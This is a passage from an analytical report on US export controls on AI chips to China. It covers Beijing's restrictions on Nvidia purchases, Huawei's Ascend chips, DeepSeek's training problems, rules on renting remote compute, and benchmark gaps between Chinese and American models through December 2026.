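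The US government meanwhile approved sales of almost 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to work faster on H200 applications. On 18 November, during the Megaspeed affair, Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that Nvidia had stopped its AI chip sales to China. Harvey Jones, Nvidia's newly appointed chair, said that national security concerns were causing "major changes in our marketplace".

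### How the restrictions differ

News reports often call all of these measures bans, but they work differently.

| Measure | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Informal guidance | H20, 2024 and August 2025 | Discouraged purchases and made companies justify them |
| Order to named companies | RTX Pro 6000D, September 2025 | Ended tests and cancelled orders for one product |
| Customs refusal | H200, January 2026 | Stopped shipments at the border |
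| Case-by-case approval | H200, 2026 | Let in small numbers for chosen companies |
| Procurement rule | State-funded data centres, November 2025 | Reserved these projects for Chinese AI chips |

Beijing can easily tighten or drop informal guidance because it has published nothing that it would have to retract. Companies also have to guess what the guidance allows, which may make them more cautious than officials intended. Customs refusals stop shipments regardless of who ordered them, but they don't affect chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia. The procurement rule, which Reuters reported in November 2025, doesn't apply to privately funded data centres. Unlike the other measures, it gives Chinese chipmakers customers who cannot go back to Nvidia when Washington or Beijing changes its mind.

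### Faster AI now or independence later

Chinese commentators disagreed about whether to buy the H200. Supporters argued that China had enough engineers and ideas but too little computing power, which slowed training and limited how widely companies could use their models. The Securities Times, a Chinese financial newspaper, wrote that chips like the H100 and H200 were still better suited to training-heavy work.

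Opponents pointed to the H20 ban, which came without warning after Chinese companies had built systems around the chip. A December commentary in the Economic Daily, another official newspaper, argued that temporarily loosening controls could not restore the trust that erratic US policy had destroyed. The US approved the H200 in January and conducted a security review in February, which did little to answer that objection.

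Beijing was also concerned that H200 sales would make Chinese developers more dependent on Nvidia's software. Developers program Nvidia's chips with the company's own platform, CUDA, and the more code they write for it, the harder it is to move to an alternative such as Huawei's CANN. Wang and Delach show that American supporters of the sales, including Jensen Huang and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks, expected the same effect and counted it as a benefit to the US. American speeches about keeping China dependent on US technology therefore strengthened the Chinese case for refusing the chips.

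Chinese chipmakers also need customers in order to improve. "If you don't use them, the gap will always be there," said Zhou Hongyi, co-founder of the security company Qihoo 360, which had switched to Huawei chips. Zhou's company is under US sanctions and had little choice, but his argument is good. It also helps explain why the government would overrule its own technology companies. A company that uses a weaker Chinese chip instead of Nvidia's gives up performance but helps improve the Chinese chip for everyone, including its competitors.

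The July 2026 arrangement, with some Nvidia chips for training and Chinese ones for inference, was a compromise between the two camps. It gave domestic chipmakers a large market where they were closer to competitive. But it did little to reduce dependence on Nvidia's software, because researchers would keep developing models in CUDA.

### Why Beijing refused

Security fears may well be sincere, but they explain only part of what Beijing did. Officials who believed that Nvidia's chips contained a kill switch would hardly let ByteDance and Tencent install 10,000 each. They might accept the risk in a cluster that trains chatbots but not in a bank or a telephone network, and state-linked companies of that kind had already been buying more Chinese chips before the summons. That distinction would explain a rule about where the chips may go, but not a quota of Chinese chips with every H200. Nvidia's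 decision in November 2026 to make overseas buyers run location-tracking software will probably strengthen Chinese suspicions, although a company that can locate a chip can't necessarily switch it off.

Semafor suggested in September 2025 that Beijing might be trying to push Washington into allowing more exports. The timing fits, since Trump approved the H200 less than three months after the RTX Pro 6000D order. But Chinese customs then blocked the H200. Beijing could have been holding out for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, but that would have meant leaving hundreds of thousands of H200s in Hong Kong while Chinese developers were short of computing power.

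Supporting domestic chipmakers is the motive that best fits the record. Beijing has backed the industry with as much as $70bn, according to Wang and Delach, and both the proposed quota and the preference for Chinese inference chips would send it customers. This motive also explains the easing in July, because the H200s Beijing let in were for training, where Chinese chips were furthest behind. It explains the January halt less well, unless officials had not yet decided how many imports they could allow without hurting Chinese sales.

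Beijing's effort to turn buyers away from Nvidia may face an even larger test. In October 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia card that complies with US rules. The list price was over $35bn in total, or roughly $12,000 a card. If companies use them mainly for inference, the cards would compete directly with the Chinese processors that Beijing has been trying to promote. The orders show that the companies want the cards, but they had also planned to buy the RTX Pro 6000D before the CAC told them to cancel.

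## Whether the controls hold back Chinese frontier training: the evidence to December 2026

Supporters of the US controls say the controls limit the models Chinese developers can train. Critics say they fail to do so, or that they strengthen Nvidia's Chinese rivals by sending them customers. Both sides could be right, because the controls may leave a developer short of chips and also increase Huawei's chip sales. Olcott reported evidence for each view in 2025, much of it about Huawei.

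### Why Huawei aimed at inference

In January 2025 Olcott reported that Huawei was pitching its Ascend AI chips to Chinese companies for inference. Inference was an easier market to enter than training. A finished model usually fits on one server or a few, and each copy answers requests independently, so a faulty chip affects only some users. In a large training run, one failure can stop thousands of chips until engineers restart the run from the last saved copy.

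Huawei's hardware was also weaker than Nvidia's. Epoch AI calculated in July 2025 that Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, performed about a third as many operations per second as the B200 and moved data to and from memory at 40% of the speed. The links Huawei designed for a system of 384 chips carried less than half as much data as Nvidia's. Developers also complained that Huawei's software crashed often and was badly documented. The company sent teams of engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to help them convert code written for Nvidia chips.

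These problems make training on Chinese chips more expensive but not impossible. Epoch AI found that more than 90% of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western hardware. The first model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese hardware came in January 2024 from iFlytek, which Olcott and her colleagues had found renting A100s a year earlier. But the training runs Huawei had disclosed used only several thousand chips, while Epoch AI estimated that frontier training used hundreds of thousands.

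### DeepSeek's failed training run

In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had delayed its next model, R2, after trying to train it on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*, Chinese regulators had encouraged DeepSeek to switch to Ascend after it released R1 in January. Persistent technical problems kept the company from completing a successful training run, even with Huawei engineers on site. It went back to Nvidia chips for training, kept Ascend for inference and missed a planned launch in May. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) gives a similar account, but both outlets relied on the Financial Times, so neither independently confirms its report.

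The episode is good evidence that training a leading model on Huawei's chips was hard in 2025. It is weaker evidence about the US controls, because DeepSeek had Nvidia chips to go back to and lost time by following Beijing's advice. Ritwik Gupta, the Berkeley researcher who co-wrote *Whack-a-Chip*, told the Financial Times that Huawei was probably having "growing pains" and would eventually catch up.

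In December 2025 The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek was using smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips to develop an upcoming model. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), the chips were first installed in data centres in countries that permitted their sale. After passing inspection there, the equipment was dismantled and shipped to China. An unnamed senior Trump administration official later said that DeepSeek had trained its V4 model in China on Nvidia's most advanced chips. If these accounts are right, the controls made getting the chips slow and risky for DeepSeek but did not prevent it.

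Huawei still benefited from V4. Shortly before the launch, Liu reported in *DeepSeek's New AI Model Will Be a Victory for Huawei* that the model would run on Huawei's latest chips. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered hundreds of thousands of them in preparation. But the official's account suggests that DeepSeek was still using different chips for training than for running its models, as it had in 2025.

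### Did the controls build up Huawei?

In May 2025 Olcott reported that Jensen Huang had called the export controls "a failure" and argued that they were helping Chinese competitors. He had an obvious commercial interest in saying so, but Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50%.

Market share, however, measures Nvidia's losses rather than China's computing power. A ban that worked perfectly would have reduced Nvidia's share to zero. Whether the controls failed in Huang's sense depends on how much of the lost supply Chinese chipmakers could replace. Epoch AI reported that Huawei was aiming to make 400,000 Ascend chips in 2025. Depending on the mix of models, those chips would have the arithmetic capacity of roughly 150,000 to 300,000 H100s, well below the 480,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought into China that year.

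Huawei has had more trouble making chips than finding customers. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that SMIC, the Chinese company that makes most of Huawei's chips, is running at 98% of capacity, and that buyers such as DeepSeek face waits of more than a year for Huawei's latest chips. New orders can help pay for future factories but can't add much to output now.

The US and its allies also restrict the machines that China needs to make advanced chips, most importantly the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon. Epoch AI wrote in 2025 that fewer than half of the advanced chips SMIC made with its inferior equipment reportedly worked, compared with about 90% at Nvidia's supplier TSMC. In December 2025 Olcott reported on Chinese efforts to retrofit chipmaking machines. Retrofitting can get more out of a factory's existing equipment, but it does not supply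 the newer machines the factory cannot buy. Gao (2026) reported in July that a global memory shortage would probably also limit the growth of Chinese AI chip companies.

Huang's argument therefore applies to the chip controls, which push customers towards Huawei. The equipment controls limit how many of those customers Huawei can supply. Beijing also didn't need American pressure to start supporting domestic chips, since its 2017 AI development plan already named hardware as a weakness. The controls probably had more influence on companies such as ByteDance and Tencent, which would otherwise have had little reason to buy a weaker chip.

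### Training on chips in other countries

Besides buying Huawei chips or smuggled chips, Chinese companies could lawfully rent remote access to chips in other countries, since BIS did not count a rental as an export. Kok and colleagues cite an estimate by Sigrid Wang of the advisory firm Hutong Research that by November 2026 data centres abroad supplied about 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms.

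The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected that this overseas capacity would grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. If 1 million is about 30% of the total, Chinese firms have roughly 3.3 million altogether, and the projected growth of 1.8 million would be more than half of that. This calculation is rough because it combines estimates from two organisations, but it suggests that Chinese developers would lose much more future growth than current capacity if the overseas route were closed.

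Nvidia had begun to limit the business before Washington did. On 3 November 2026 the Financial Times, citing five people familiar with the matter, reported that Nvidia was telling cloud providers to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers. According to *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026), Nvidia's sales staff passed on the requirement verbally, and it covered only new contracts. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report. A Singaporean company told the Financial Times that providers outside the US would struggle to find enough non-Chinese customers.

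Days later, the scandal over Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang made Chinese companies fear that Washington would act too. The Business Times' *China AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity amid spy scandal* (2026) reported on 12 November that some had contacted overseas data centres to reserve capacity, and that smaller AI developers were considering doing the same.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

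On 16 November BIS filed a rule on remote access, which took effect three days later. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

The rule restricts the supply of chips and does not treat the rental itself as an export. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or their foreign subsidiaries. The requirement also covers later transfers and changes of use, so an operator cannot buy chips for European customers and then freely switch them to Chinese ones. The rule separately requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying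 American companies.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is around 760 H100s, or about 330 B200s. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that operate together.

That is far too few chips for frontier training, but enough for smaller projects. 01.ai's $3mn budget could have rented 2,000 A100s for about twelve weeks. Those chips would have totalled roughly 10 million units, just under the limit. A developer might also rent from several unconnected data centres, but it could not easily use them for one large training run.

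Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Those restrictions could cut an operator off from Nvidia's next chips, which would make it hard to keep its other customers. Some existing contracts may continue if BIS grants licences. BIS also made claims about the legality of earlier remote access that Morrison Foerster calls contestable.

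Suppliers have been stricter than the rule requires. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that sellers were refusing chips to specialist cloud companies that rented any capacity to Chinese firms, even amounts below the limit. At least two of Nvidia's server partners have suspended deliveries to customers in Southeast Asia, and bankers have stopped work on a $480mn loan for a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance.

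### How far behind are Chinese models?

The best Chinese models are not far behind American ones, although one might expect them to be if the controls seriously limited training. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long ago a publicly available closed model had first matched the score of the best open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download. On 3 December the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot released the model's weights on 4 November, and it grew because no stronger open-weight model came out after that.

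The size of the gap depends heavily on which tests are used. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months on its own index since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a much larger gap on private tests, whose questions developers cannot see. This suggests public tests overstate how capable open models are, perhaps because developers can tune their models to them.

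| Measure | Gap between open-weight and closed models |
|---|---|
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro on release | 64 days |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | 8 to 10 months |

None of these measures compares China with the US directly. The open-weight group includes American models, and the closed group could include Chinese ones. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

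Even the smallest gap in the table does not show that Chinese developers have plenty of chips. A benchmark score measures how good a model is, not how many users its developer can serve or how many experiments the developer can run at once. Developers who follow the leaders also know more about which ideas work, so they can waste less computing power on failures. Moonshot also did not have to train a new base model for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes it as the existing K3 model with substantially more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts. That additional training still took more computing power.

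Chinese developers may also have trained their models on chips that the controls were supposed to deny them, or on chips rented abroad. A small gap would then be evidence that the controls leaked, and the November rule could widen it by closing one of the leaks. It is too early to tell whether it will, because developers trained the models released by early December with computing power they had before the rule.

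The results do count against the strongest version of the case for the controls. Four years after the first rule, Chinese developers can still produce models close to the best public American ones. Raschka's figures don't show them falling steadily further behind either. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind on release in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. *How far behind are open models?* instead finds that the gap was smallest around the time of R1. Chinese models might have been level or ahead without the controls, but benchmark scores cannot settle that.

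### Complaints, prices and the real shortage

Chinese executives say the November rule will hurt. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, told investors on 18 November that less access to advanced computing could lengthen development of a future generation of its Hunyuan model. "It sets everyone back in China," he said. The next day Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company could scale back its long-term target for expanding its data centres.

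These statements are not measurements, since Lau did not say how many chips Tencent would lose or how long the delay might be, and Wu described something Alibaba might do. A company can also blame the controls for delays with other causes, or exaggerate their effect to win easier terms from either government. Others may play down a shortage to avoid worrying customers and investors. Tencent and Alibaba are also better protected than most, because they invested early in their own data centres. A Maybank analyst told Kok and colleagues that start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax were the most vulnerable, since they might have to rent computing power from their larger rivals.

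Prices are stronger evidence of a shortage. The Financial Times reported that in October 2026 a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips cost about $600,000 on the international market and about $2.8mn in China, more than four and a half times as much, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *媒体：英伟达要求数据中心客户减少对华业务* (2026). In September 2024 an H100 in Shenzhen had cost only 15% to 30% more than Nvidia's official price. The B300 is a newer chip, but buyers would hardly pay such a premium if they could easily get the same computing power elsewhere. The October price also predates the remote access rule, so the shortage was already severe before that rule.

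Washington is only partly responsible. Demand for AI has also grown, and Beijing has held up about 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong. These have roughly the same arithmetic capacity as 600,000 H100s, so they would add almost a fifth to the 3.3 million H100-equivalents that Chinese firms appear to have.
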